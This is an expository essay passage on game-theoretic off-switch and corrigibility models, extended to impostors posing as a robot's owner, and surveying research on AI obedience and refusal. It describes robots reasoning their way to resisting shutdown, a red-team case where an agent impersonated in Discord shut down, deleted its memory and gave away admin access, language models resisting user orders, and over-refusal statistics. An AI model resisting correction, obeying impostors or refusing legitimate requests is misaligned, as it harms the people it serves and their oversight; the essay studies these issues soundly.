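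### The closest published model

The nearest published result is the adversary game in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, by Edmund Dable-Heath, Boyko Vodenicharski and James Bishop of the Alan Turing Institute. They had cybersecurity in mind, where a program defending a network might disrupt critical systems while trying to drive out an attacker, so its operators want it to accept supervision.

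The game has three players, an adversary, a defender and a human. The adversary chooses one of two moves. The defender chooses one of the same two moves or asks the human. The human knows the payoffs, has seen the adversary's move, and tells the defender which move to make. The defender doesn't know which payoffs apply and has only a probability distribution over possible games. The human picks the better move for the defender with probability p, and otherwise the worse one. The adversary believes that it is playing against the defender alone.

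Theorem 1 gives two inequalities, one for each of the defender's own moves, and the defender should ask when asking beats both. They look complicated because they keep track of four payoffs and of how often the adversary makes each move, but they can be condensed. Let D be the amount by which the defender's first move beats its second, given the actual game and the adversary's move. The inequalities then amount to a single condition:

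p > (1 + |E[D]| / E|D|) / 2

This is the same threshold as for Ruth and Colin, with D in place of U and p in place of q. For example, suppose the adversary always makes its first move. In one of two equally likely games, the defender's two moves are worth 4 and 2, and in the other they are worth 2 and 3. D is 2 in the first game and −1 in the second, so the defender should ask only if p is above two-thirds.

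Three corollaries follow. If the human is rational and on the defender's side (p = 1), any real uncertainty about which move is better gives the defender a reason to ask. If the human chooses at random (p = 1/2), asking is at best as good as acting independently. If the human is rational but misaligned (p = 0), the defender never has a reason to ask, no matter how uncertain it is. Dable-Heath and colleagues also plotted the condition over all pairs of two-move symmetric games. On average, the trust the defender needs in order to ask falls almost in a straight line as its uncertainty about the game grows. They expect the defender to ask less often when there are more moves and adversaries, because one person's advice then gives it less information.

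In another game by Dable-Heath and colleagues, two robots serve the same human but are unsure whether their interests conflict. For some beliefs, a robot prefers supervision more as the human becomes less reliable. The researchers call this counterintuitive. It means a designer can't assume that lowering a robot's trust in the person at the switch will make it more independent.

The adversary game has several gaps as a model of an impostor. The adversary and the untrustworthy human are separate players, and an adversary that doesn't know about the human has no reason to take her place. The theorem also averages the payoffs and the adversary's moves separately, although the adversary knows the payoffs and would adjust its moves to them. This omits the link between stakes and attacks that raised Ruth's threshold from 0.78 to 0.88. Finally, the game uses a single number, p, for both a confused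 human and a hostile one.

The most important omission is that the defender never learns anything about who the human is. Its belief about her, p, stays fixed. Dable-Heath and colleagues propose that future work let the robots update on the human's answers, but the robots would only learn which game they are playing. The researchers expect robots that learn the game too well to stop asking the human.

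A robot that judged who was at the switch only by that person's answers would come to trust people who agreed with it and suspect people who stopped it. If q is 0.9 before the robot asks about the papers, approval raises it to 0.95 and a press lowers it to 0.80, because Colin is more likely than Ruth to stop a plan that the robot thinks is good. Evidence that doesn't depend on the answer, such as a voice or a key, avoids this problem.

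### Other recent off-switch models

The models that Agrawal and colleagues survey add costly messages, players who each see only part of the situation, and tasks with many steps, but none lets someone else answer in the human's place. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a human who tells the robot her preferences has no incentive to lie. This holds because the robot works for whoever sends the message. If it worked for Ruth no matter who was speaking, Colin would have an incentive to lie.

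In the newest model, the robot also has private knowledge. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that wants to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket that the floor operator cannot see. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the chance of a fault at 30 per cent, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve without looking closely. The robot anticipates this, makes the grab without asking, and brings down the stack. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop it when it asked.

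Tong's operator is the rightful principal, but until she learns to read the robot's question as a warning, she behaves just like the impostor who approves everything. The model can also include an actual impostor. Asking costs 100, and the robot thinks the operator is equally likely to have or lack the preferences that make an accident so bad. Without impostors, the expected saving from asking about a faulty shelf is half of 840, or 420, well above the cost. If the operator is genuine with probability q, and an opposed impostor would approve the grab, the expected saving is 420q, so the robot should ask whenever q is above about 0.24.

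The threshold is low because Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. If it already knows the plan is dangerous, asking an impostor who approves the plan is no worse than going ahead without asking, apart from the burden of asking. Ruth's robot, by contrast, has a plan that is probably good, and an impostor can spoil it.

### Paying to find out who is there

Ruth's robot could check who is in the hall before it says anything about the papers. Suppose the check is perfect. If it finds Ruth, the robot waits for her answer, which is worth 1.40. If it finds Colin, it does what it thinks best, which is worth 1. Without the check, the robot gets whichever is larger, 1 from acting or qA + (1 − q)B from waiting. The difference is what the check is worth:

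| Chance that it is Ruth, q | Best move without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | act | 0.20 |
| 0.78 | wait or act | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | wait | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | wait | 0.01 |

Checking the person's identity helps most at the threshold, where asking and acting have equal expected value, and least when the robot is nearly certain who is there. If looking at a face reduces the payoff by 0.02 in these units, the robot should look whenever q is between about 0.05 and 0.985.

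Real checks make mistakes. Suppose q is 0.5 before a check that accepts Ruth 95 per cent of the time and Colin 5 per cent of the time. If the person passes, q rises to 0.95 and the robot waits. This check is worth 0.15, against 0.20 for a perfect one. If the check instead accepts Colin 30 per cent of the time, a pass raises q only to 0.76, still below the 0.78 needed for the robot to wait. The robot would then act whatever the result, so the check is worth nothing.

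The poor check looks better than this if Colin decides whether to come. If a visit takes 0.5 off his payoff, it is worthwhile only when he has at least a 28 per cent chance of getting past the check, so a check that stops three-quarters of impostors keeps him at home. The robot can then wait for Ruth whenever she passes, and she gets about 1.38 on average. But the robot has to keep checking after the visits stop. If it concludes from a quiet month that nobody is trying to get in, and so stops checking, Colin has a reason to come again.

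*Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reports attacks by researchers on AI agents with their own email and chat accounts, shows that an agent can detect an impostor in one channel and miss him in another. One researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID was not the owner's and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where the agent relied on the name and the tone of the conversation. It accepted an order to shut down the system, deleted the files that held its memory, and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one of them found this gap. Since attackers look for the weakest channel, the calculation should use that channel's error rate.

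Another researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents refused to believe him. They asked the Discord account, and took its user's reply that he was still their creator as confirmation. They were right, but anyone who had stolen the account would have given the same reply. A test that an impostor passes as easily as the owner leaves q unchanged, so it has no value to the robot, even if it makes the robot more confident.

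## When the robot and the human know different things about who is at the switch

In the original off-switch game, the robot knows nothing that Ruth doesn't. But a real robot's camera may have recorded Colin letting himself in while Ruth was at work. Ruth may also know something the robot doesn't. For instance, a neighbour might ring to tell her that Colin is in her house while the robot is still mistaking his orders for hers.

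*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) has the human and the robot each privately observe part of a randomly chosen state of the world. The moves are the same as in the original game, and the shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Asking does not reduce the payoff, and both players know how likely each state is and which parts of it each player can observe. The optimal pair of policies is the one with the highest average payoff.

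### Deleting files

A user asks a robot to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot writes code that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 ("legacy") or version 2.0 ("modern"), and only the robot knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
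|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, its question gives her no information about the code. With version 1.0 she expects a payoff of −1 and refuses, and with version 2.0 she expects +2 and agrees. The code runs in two of the four equally likely cases, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The robot does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from its question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no pair of policies does better. Even though the user is perfectly rational and the robot's only goal is to benefit her, half the time she has no chance to stop it.

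### Who should decide

Garber and colleagues also show that if the robot's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always waits for her decision. If the human's observations add nothing to what the robot knows, the robot never needs to wait. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, which is why its robot can always defer to a rational human.

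Communication can create either case. If the robot could tell the user which code it had written, it could always ask and she would always decide correctly, raising the average payoff to 2. If she could instead tell the robot everything she knew, it would never need her approval.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the optimal robot always asks if the user sees only the first digit. If she sees the whole number, the robot runs one of its two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the robot less information may also make it ask less often.

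Limited communication can have the same effect. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a robot that can observe three things, two of them rare and with very high stakes. If it can send no messages, it always waits, and the average payoff is 7.5. With two possible messages, it waits only in the two rare cases, where it tells the human which one it has seen, and acts alone in the common case. This raises the payoff to 9.75. If each rare case has a probability of 5 per cent, the robot then waits in one round in ten instead of every round. With three messages it can always wait again, and the payoff is 10.25.

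The human's payoff goes up in each example, but Garber and colleagues argue that losing the switch can still matter because a payoff function may leave out part of what she wants. A robot that maximizes such a function can avoid shutdown against her real interests. They leave open how often this happens in practice. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that a robot can be exactly corrigible in one round of this game, but also that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after an adversary has hacked it.

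### Evidence that only the robot has

Garber and colleagues do not consider impostors, so this application of their game to Ruth's house is not one of their results. Whoever is in the hall knows who he is, while the robot has only a camera image, so the robot's evidence about his identity adds nothing to what he knows. Their result that a robot can always defer to a human who is better informed in this way assumes that both players share a payoff, so it does not apply to Colin. Knowing more than the robot makes an opposed impostor more dangerous, whereas it makes Ruth a better judge of her interests.

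The robot therefore has to rely on its own evidence, which Ruth may not be able to see. Suppose the person in the hall is Ruth with probability 0.9, and that the camera flags Colin 95 per cent of the time and Ruth, by mistake, 5 per cent of the time. After a flag, the probability that the person is Ruth drops to 0.32, below the threshold of 0.78, so the robot throws the papers out without asking. On average the camera raises Ruth's payoff from 1.22 to 1.33. But in nearly a third of flagged cases the person is Ruth, who sees the robot ignore her and can't tell whether it has mistaken her for someone else or is broken.

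It would help the operator to know what the robot's silence means. If it skips the question only after a flag, she can work out that it has taken her for a stranger, and show it her key. Tong suggests that a supervisor can learn to read such signals either from the accidents that follow when she trusts the robot too much, or because the robot keeps sending the signal until she notices. With the warehouse numbers, a first request that the operator will ignore is still worth making if the robot puts the chance that she minds accidents above about 0.12 divided by the discount factor.

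Colin can learn to read the signals too. If the robot asks him about the papers, he knows he has passed the check. If it doesn't, he knows the camera has caught him, and he can wear a hat next time. In Garber and colleagues' game, more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but that guarantee also depends on the robot and the human sharing the same payoff. A robot that suspects the person in front of it should send its explanation to Ruth's phone, where Colin won't see it.

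### Evidence that only Ruth has

Suppose Ruth is at the office and knows Colin is in her hall, but the robot believes he is Ruth. She has the decisive information but can't act on it in the game, because only the person at the switch can make the human's move.

Ruth could ring the robot and say, "That isn't me." Suppose she finds out about 80 per cent of Colin's visits and calls each time, and that nobody else can make such a call. Then a call proves that the person in the hall is Colin. If no call comes, the probability that it is Ruth rises from 0.90 to 0.98. The robot can now decide for itself, as in the case where the human can tell it everything.

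If Colin can imitate Ruth on the phone, he can ring from anywhere on the days when she is at home. If he does so on 20 per cent of those days, the probability that the person in the hall is Ruth falls to 0.69 after a call, and the robot stops asking that person, even when it is Ruth. If he rings on 40 per cent of those days, the probability after a call is 0.82, and the robot keeps trusting whoever is in the hall, so Ruth's genuine warnings have no effect. The robot's response changes when he rings on about 31 per cent of those days.

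### Four conditions for shutting down when needed

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a robot that acts first, perhaps in a way that influences the human, then hears whether she wants it to shut down, and then decides whether to comply. They call it shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for her than shutting down, judged by what she can observe. They prove that an assistance-game robot is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

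1. The robot can tell exactly what the human's preferences are from what it observes.
2. The robot's decision determines whether it actually shuts down.
3. The human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The robot knows everything the human observes, apart from her preferences, which the first condition covers.

The first and fourth conditions let the robot work out whether she would ask for shutdown. The third implies that shutting down is better if she would ask for it, so a robot that maximizes her utility chooses to shut down. The second ensures that the shutdown happens.

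An impostor can break three of these conditions without touching the robot. The first can fail if the robot learned its preferences from Colin, because it may then be certain about the wrong person's wishes. It can still hold if the robot learned everything from Ruth before he arrived. Colin breaks the third whenever he stops a plan that would have been good for her. The fourth fails because whether something counts as a shutdown request now depends on who makes it, so a robot that may meet impostors would always have to know who is at the switch. The second fails only if Colin interferes with the machinery, for example by pulling out the plug.

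A shutdown-aligned robot need not be obedient. It could manipulate a person into giving reversed answers and then do the opposite of what she says. Carey and Everitt therefore define a stricter property, shutdown instructability. The robot must obey every request to shut down, must make sure that the human is vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average. They note that a robot has this property only relative to a particular human and interaction. Replacing Ruth with Colin can therefore remove it without any change in the robot:

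| Impostor | Asks for needless shutdowns (breaks condition 3) | Misses needed shutdowns (not vigilant) |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops the robot | yes | no |
| Always approves | no | yes |
| Chooses at random | yes | yes |
| Opposed | yes | yes |

Someone who always presses the button counts as vigilant, because vigilance allows unnecessary shutdown requests. Ruth loses the benefit of the robot's work, but if the robot is obedient and cautious, she is no worse off on average than with it switched off. An obedient robot does not protect her in this way from someone who approves everything.

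Carey and Everitt also show that a wrong model of how people report their wishes can make an assistance-game robot harmful. In their example, an operator prefers one of three options and reports which one. If the robot manipulates her first, her report shifts by one option in one model and stays accurate in the other. A robot that chooses its policy for the wrong model gets an average payoff of −2/3. If it leaves her alone and does what she says, it gets 2/3 under either model. Obedience works here because an operator whom nobody has manipulated reports accurately in both models. An impostor can misreport Ruth's wishes without any manipulation by the robot, so obeying him is no safer than relying on the wrong model.

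### A forged message

In Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game, the human sends the robot a list of comparisons. In a risotto recipe, for example, she might prefer a butter level of 6.5 to one of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. The robot infers how much she might like different amounts of butter, then cooks a new recipe, keeps to the old one, or asks. The model assumes that the comparisons come from the person whose taste the robot is meant to satisfy.

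Suppose Colin adds his own comparison to Ruth's list, ranking 3.5 above 6.5. If the robot assumes that people never make mistakes, no taste curve fits both his entry and Ruth's, so the update fails, which at least shows that something is wrong. If the robot allows for mistakes, as Benavoli and colleagues also do, it concludes that Ruth can hardly tell the two amounts apart. If Colin writes the whole list, there is no contradiction for the robot to detect.

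A forged message can also stop the robot from asking the question that would have exposed the forgery. With β = 1, the robot would normally ask about the papers. Suppose Colin sends a message that the robot reads as Ruth's own estimate of 3, with a standard error of 1. The robot's average estimate rises from 1 to 2.6 and its standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.89, so it throws out the papers without asking, even if Ruth is now in the hall and would have stopped it.

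The robot may go back to asking Ruth if it suspects that the message is a forgery. A forged message would be no evidence of her wishes, so the robot's belief becomes a mixture of what it believed before the message and what it would believe if the message were genuine. It asks her when it puts the probability of forgery above about 46 per cent, so a 10 per cent suspicion would not change what it does.

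In a later version of the model, Benavoli and colleagues include the shutdown command itself in the message, alongside the preferences. They add a bonus to the robot's utility for obeying the command, whether it is to shut down or to stay on. The bonus is larger than any difference in value between tasks, so a robot with work to finish still obeys. They then give the command strict priority, so that no gain on the task, however large, can outweigh it. This prevents the robot from ignoring Ruth's order because it would rather finish the job. But the model has no variable for who sent the command, so an order forged by Colin gets the same priority, and nothing the robot has learned about Ruth's preferences can outweigh it.

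## Obeying orders or inferring preferences as protection against illegitimate commands

A robot could judge each order by what it knows about Ruth's preferences instead of always obeying. If Colin tells it to throw away her medicine, it can infer that she would not want that and refuse, without identifying the speaker. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what a robot gains and loses by treating orders this way. The paper considers a fallible owner, but the same reasoning might protect Ruth from a stranger.

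### Orders as evidence

In this model, a human gives the robot an order at every step, and the robot then chooses what to do. The human and robot share a reward, which is a weighted sum of an action's features. For a breakfast, the features might be warmth, sweetness and how long it takes to make. Only the human knows the weights, θ. She is noisily rational, so the better an order would be for her, the more likely she is to give it. The steps are independent, so the robot has no reason to try something just to see what happens.

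A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the human's preferences, θ, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate, even if the human has just ordered something else. Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot carries out the current order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the inferring robot earns on average than the obedient one.

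Suppose Ruth values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and asks for tea by mistake one morning in ten. An obedient robot earns 0.9 a day on average. A robot that has learned her taste brings coffee every morning and earns 1. It does as she asks on nine mornings in ten, so its obedience is 0.9, and it earns 0.1 more than the obedient robot, which is its autonomy advantage. The whole advantage comes from the mornings when it disobeys, because on the others both robots earn the same.

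Like the robot in the paperclip game, the best possible robot acts on the average of its belief about θ. It never does worse on average than the obedient robot, since obeying is one of its options. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she is rational, each order is the best one for her, so the robot can rule out every θ under which another order would be better. The current order is best under every θ that remains, and therefore best on average. If she makes mistakes, the robot eventually estimates θ well enough to recognize them, and then follows only the orders that are best for her. The more erratic she is, the more the robot gains over the obedient one in the long run, though it learns more slowly because each order gives it less information about θ.

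This makes it very easy for Colin to use a robot that believes Ruth is perfectly rational. The robot has to treat an order to throw away her medicine as proof that she wants it gone. Only an earlier, contradictory order could expose him, as with his forged comparison for the risotto.

Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child accidentally switch on manual driving. In their model, though, the car cannot tell the owner from the child. It refuses the child because the order looks bad, and it would refuse the same order from the owner in the same conditions.

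### The benefit of the doubt

Averaging over every possible θ takes a lot of computation. An inferring robot can do less by using the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single θ that makes the orders so far most probable, and ignoring any prior belief about what people want. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys its first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice. It obeys any first order that another inferring robot would obey.

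To see why, take a θ under which the order is best and double all the weights. The gaps between the options double while the noise stays the same, so the human becomes more likely to give that order. As the weights keep growing, the probability approaches 1. Under a θ that makes some other action better, the order's probability can never reach one half. The most probable θ is therefore always one that makes the order best, as long as the robot allows large enough weights. (It does need some limit, because otherwise there would always be a larger θ that fits slightly better.)

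Some orders call for an option that is not strictly best under any preference weights θ. Suppose the robot has three options, which score −1, 0 and 1 respectively on both of two features. Whatever the weights, either the first or the third option is at least as good as the second, so a robot that infers preferences has no reason to follow an order for the second.

Milli and colleagues call this giving people the "benefit of the doubt", which is sensible for a new robot with its rightful owner. But the robot also gives Colin the benefit of the doubt. If his first order is to hand over the spare keys, the robot obeys, because some possible person would want that.

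A wrong value of β, the human's noise, also doesn't change how the maximum-likelihood robot ranks actions. Only the ratio of θ to β affects how probable the orders are, so a wrong β scales all the estimated weights equally. The robot that averages over its beliefs lacks this protection, because β determines how much an order counts against its prior. Neither robot can allow for an opposed impostor with any positive β, because the better an order would be for Ruth, the less likely he is to give it. His behavior corresponds to a negative β, which reverses the ranking.

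### Missing features and the trial period

Milli and colleagues simulated robots with 10 possible actions at each step, 10 features and β = 2, drawing the weights and features at random from normal distributions. With the right features, the maximum-likelihood robot did better than the obedient one, and its autonomy advantage approached the maximum possible. It obeyed less often over time, until it followed only the best orders.

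Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed too often and could earn less than a blindly obedient one. When the list included extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, but it still eventually reached the largest advantage. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

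A robot that knows only the prices of ten meals can rank only the cheapest or the most expensive as best, whatever weight it puts on price. If Ruth orders one of the other eight because she likes the taste, the robot can't find a preference that justifies her order, so it overrules her. A robot that knows about more features can find preferences that justify more orders. When ten actions differ at random on ten features, each one is best under some preference.

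A robot can check for missing features by obeying every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether a maximum-likelihood robot would have obeyed if it had been the first order given. If the share that pass is clearly below 1, the robot probably lacks some features, and it stays obedient permanently. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate of the human's preferences. In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

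Milli and colleagues also describe a more gradual mixture, in which the robot obeys outright with a probability that shrinks to zero as it learns. Overall, they advise that robots should eventually decide intelligently which orders to follow but err on the side of obedience for now.

That advice assumes that the orders come from the owner. A longer list of features makes the robot more likely to believe that Ruth has an unusual wish, and therefore more likely to interpret whatever Colin says as a sign of what she wants.

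### Four orders in Ruth's house

Milli and colleagues do not consider impostors, but their policies are easy to apply to Ruth and Colin. Suppose somebody orders the robot to carry out a plan that is worth either 2 or −2 to Ruth, while doing nothing is worth 0. Without any evidence, the robot's belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Each relevant thing Ruth may have said or done earlier gives the robot an estimate of the plan's value with a standard error of 2.

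The inferring robot assumes that the order comes from a noisily rational Ruth with β = 1, and obeys if the plan's average value is positive after it has taken the order into account. By the same algebra as for the deference threshold, it refuses only if its average before the order was below −σ²/(2β). The mixed robot obeys outright one time in five and otherwise behaves like the inferring robot. The table shows how often each robot carries out the order:

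| Order | Obedient | Inferring, no readings | Inferring, four readings from Ruth | Mixed, four readings from Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, from Ruth | 100% | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Good, from Colin | 100% | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Harmful, from Ruth | 100% | 100% | 7% | 25% |
| Harmful, from Colin | 100% | 100% | 7% | 25% |

Every robot treats Ruth and Colin the same, because none of the three policies takes account of who is speaking. With four readings, the inferring robot stops most of Colin's harmful orders and most of Ruth's mistakes. It refuses about 0.6 per cent of good orders, so it does better than the obedient robot if more than about one order in 150 is harmful.

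All of that protection comes from what Ruth taught the robot before the order. With no readings it obeys Colin every time, with one reading it carries out half of his harmful orders, and with two it carries out 24 per cent. A designer can supply some protection in advance by giving the robot a prior belief. If the robot initially expects throwing away someone's medicine to be worth about −3, with a standard deviation of 2, it refuses the first such order. The maximum-likelihood robot has no prior belief, so it would obey.

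Colin can also choose orders on subjects Ruth has never mentioned, where the robot has no readings of her preferences. It may have bought her groceries for years without learning how she feels about lending her car. With four readings on each plan, Colin still has an even chance of getting at least one harmful order through if he tries ten different ones. He can also repeat a single order until it works, because the robot counts each repetition as fresh evidence of what Ruth wants.

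Ruth runs into the same resistance when she changes her mind. Suppose she gave the robot four signs that it should keep her old papers, with an average reading of −2. She has since had the papers scanned, and now she tells the robot to throw them out. The robot's mean estimate is now −1.6, with a variance of 0.8. By the same algebra, it obeys only once the number of orders times σ²/(2β), which is 0.4 here, exceeds 1.6, so she has to give the order five times. Colin would also have to give it five times, and any adjustment that made the robot believe Ruth sooner would make it believe Colin sooner too.

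If the robot explained its refusal, Ruth would at least know what had gone wrong. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine should be able to refuse orders only if it can justify its refusals, and that people should be able to override some refusals but not all. Ruth could answer that the papers are now on her computer. But if a refusal protects her from Colin, the robot has to know who is overriding it.

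Other models of disobedience base refusal on the safety of whoever gives the order. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) starts from the example of a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. The handler proposes a move, and the dog obeys or refuses. The handler can see which moves reach the goal, but only the dog can tell harmful moves from merely useless ones. The dog earns 1 for blocking a harmful move and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one, so its best strategy is to obey unless the move would hurt the handler. If a safe route to the goal exists, the handler and dog reach the goal when both play their best strategies.

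Where no safe route exists, the two can get stuck in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. The handler keeps proposing harmful moves and the dog keeps blocking them, so they make no progress. The dog would prefer to stay in the trap because it earns a reward for blocking. If Colin takes the harness, the dog protects Colin. It has no reason to refuse an order that harms only Ruth, and it would lose a point for refusing.

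### A trial period with the wrong person

During the trial period, the robot does whatever Colin tells it to. He can also influence what happens afterwards, because he supplies the data for the robot's test.

Suppose the robot uses a ten-order trial and requires more than 90 per cent of the orders to make sense. A single order that no preference could justify, such as one for a mid-priced meal when price is the only feature the robot considers, makes the test fail. The robot then concludes that it lacks some features and keeps blindly obeying both Colin and Ruth. Colin can make the test fail only if the robot's list of features is short enough to leave some orders unexplained.

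If all of Colin's orders make sense, the robot passes the test and starts to infer preferences from a history of orders that are partly or wholly his. The test checks each order separately, so the robot would pass even if Ruth and Colin took turns telling it to turn the heating up and down, because each order fits some preference. The robot could check whether one θ fits the whole trial, but a noisy Ruth contradicts herself too, so contradictions alone don't prove that a second person is giving orders.

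The test works if Ruth is alone with the robot for the whole trial, but she needs some other way to keep Colin out. Even then, the robot learns from it only whether its list of features is long enough.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The more readings the robot has, the less any order changes its conclusions. Ruth sees this as another case of the problem of fully updated deference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, first raised that objection against the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley and which develops assistance games.

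*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute with an example. A robot thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with a probability of one third. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, so it rules out blue. If it picks either red paperclips or yellow staples, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it makes half of each, it is certain to achieve half the possible value. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want, which is better as long as they would achieve more than half the possible value by themselves. With thousands of possibilities left instead of two, the robot's guesses would be much worse and the case for letting itself be switched off much stronger.

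MIRI points out that the robot can also refuse to be switched off, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then produce exactly what they want. This is better than switching off unless people would do nearly as well without the robot. Because the robot can predict this, it has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain. The result is a disaster if people want something the robot never included among the possibilities.

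*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a short online post, argues that uncertainty makes an agent cautious only if the agent expects to learn more. Once it expects no further evidence, it acts on the average of its remaining beliefs, as if it were certain.

Russell replied that no designer should give a robot the belief in the example, which assigns zero probability to everything people might want except three kinds of office supplies. He argued that if the robot ended up with a goal that differed from the true one by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also asked what harm there was in a robot that refused to switch off only to keep watching, if watching was guaranteed to be harmless. If watching might do harm, the robot would have a reason to ask permission first.

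Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write to end up far from human values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct.

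Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a robot in an assistance game may refuse to be switched off, and sees nothing wrong with this if its model is correct. An angry toddler may wish that its parents were dead, but parents who cared only about the toddler would not grant the wish. Shah also thinks that such a robot would be slow to consider its learning complete. If it had billions of years ahead of it, it would be worth spending a thousand years on a single question, even if the answer had only slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it did afterwards. He does not think assistance games solve the alignment problem, because nobody knows how to specify exactly the range of possible preferences or the link between preferences and behaviour, and a small error might cause a catastrophe. A commenter on the post about information gain similarly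 describes the robot as "aligned but not corrigible".

To be correct, the model used by Ruth's robot must include the fact that the orders it learned from were hers. If the orders did come from her, the robot's resistance to correction protects her, because Colin's orders won't change its estimate of what she wants. If Colin filled the human role while the robot was learning, it becomes certain of his wishes and treats Ruth's protests like the toddler's tantrum. Shah's argument that the robot will take its time doesn't help here, because another thousand years of watching Colin would only make it more certain. With the wrong teacher, the robot ends up with the kind of uncorrectable model that Yudkowsky fears, even if it has the right list of possible preferences and reasons without error.

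### Language models and doubtful orders

Language models don't normally keep an explicit probability distribution over what their users want, so the theorems above do not describe them directly. But researchers can measure when a model follows an order that seems to be a bad idea.

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one marshmallow now or two later. In each of 15 rounds, the model chooses to take or wait. In one version, taking yields one marshmallow and waiting to the end yields two, but the user orders the model to take. Obeying shows that a user can exploit the model. In the other version, taking yields one marshmallow for every remaining round, up to 15, while waiting to the end yields three, and the user orders the model to wait. Obeying in this version shows that a user can stop the model.

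Seven of the twelve models mostly followed both orders, and their first explanation mentioned the instruction in 265 of the 268 trials in which they obeyed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both orders almost every time. Opus 4.6 took the marshmallows in 19 of the 20 trials in which the user told it to wait, and in 11 of those it called the instruction a test or an attempt at manipulation. One small model seemed hard to stop only because it mistook the last round for the end of the session.

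Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take and accepted the order to wait, the combination that Bühler and colleagues present as desirable. But these two models waited in all 40 of their trials, and a model that always waits regardless of orders would have done the same. Running the experiment with the second set of payoffs and no instruction would show whether they wait because the user told them to.

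If the result holds up, it suggests a defence that does not depend on knowing who gives the order. A robot that accepts orders to stop but questions orders to act would limit Colin mostly to wasting its time. The loss can still be large, since an obedient model in the experiment gave up one marshmallow when the user told it to take and up to twelve when told to wait.

Bühler and colleagues tested models with a single user and gave them no particular reason to doubt that user's authority. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied models that had good reason to question a rule. They used a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help getting round rules, then gave the requests to 18 language model configurations. Some of the rules came from bodies with no right to impose them, some were unjust or unfairly applied, and some were sound but had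 a justified exception. A control group of rules deserved compliance.

The models helped with 24.6 per cent of the requests where the user had a good reason to break the rule, and with 4.2 per cent of the controls. They helped most often, in 32.9 per cent of cases, when whoever made the rule had no authority to make it. In 57.5 per cent of the cases with a good reason, the models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, though the human reviewers thought the automated grader was too generous on this measure. More than half of the refusals included such a discussion. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of the justified requests, more than any other model, but it also helped with a third of the controls, so it was more permissive than the others but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

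In these cases the person refused is the one with the better claim. If Colin changed the code on Ruth's front door and she asked such a model how to get round it, the model might well agree that he had no right to change it and still not help her.

Identity checks can fail too. According to *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), some assistants correctly reply that they cannot verify a user's claim to be their developer, but may treat the claim as established after they question the user.

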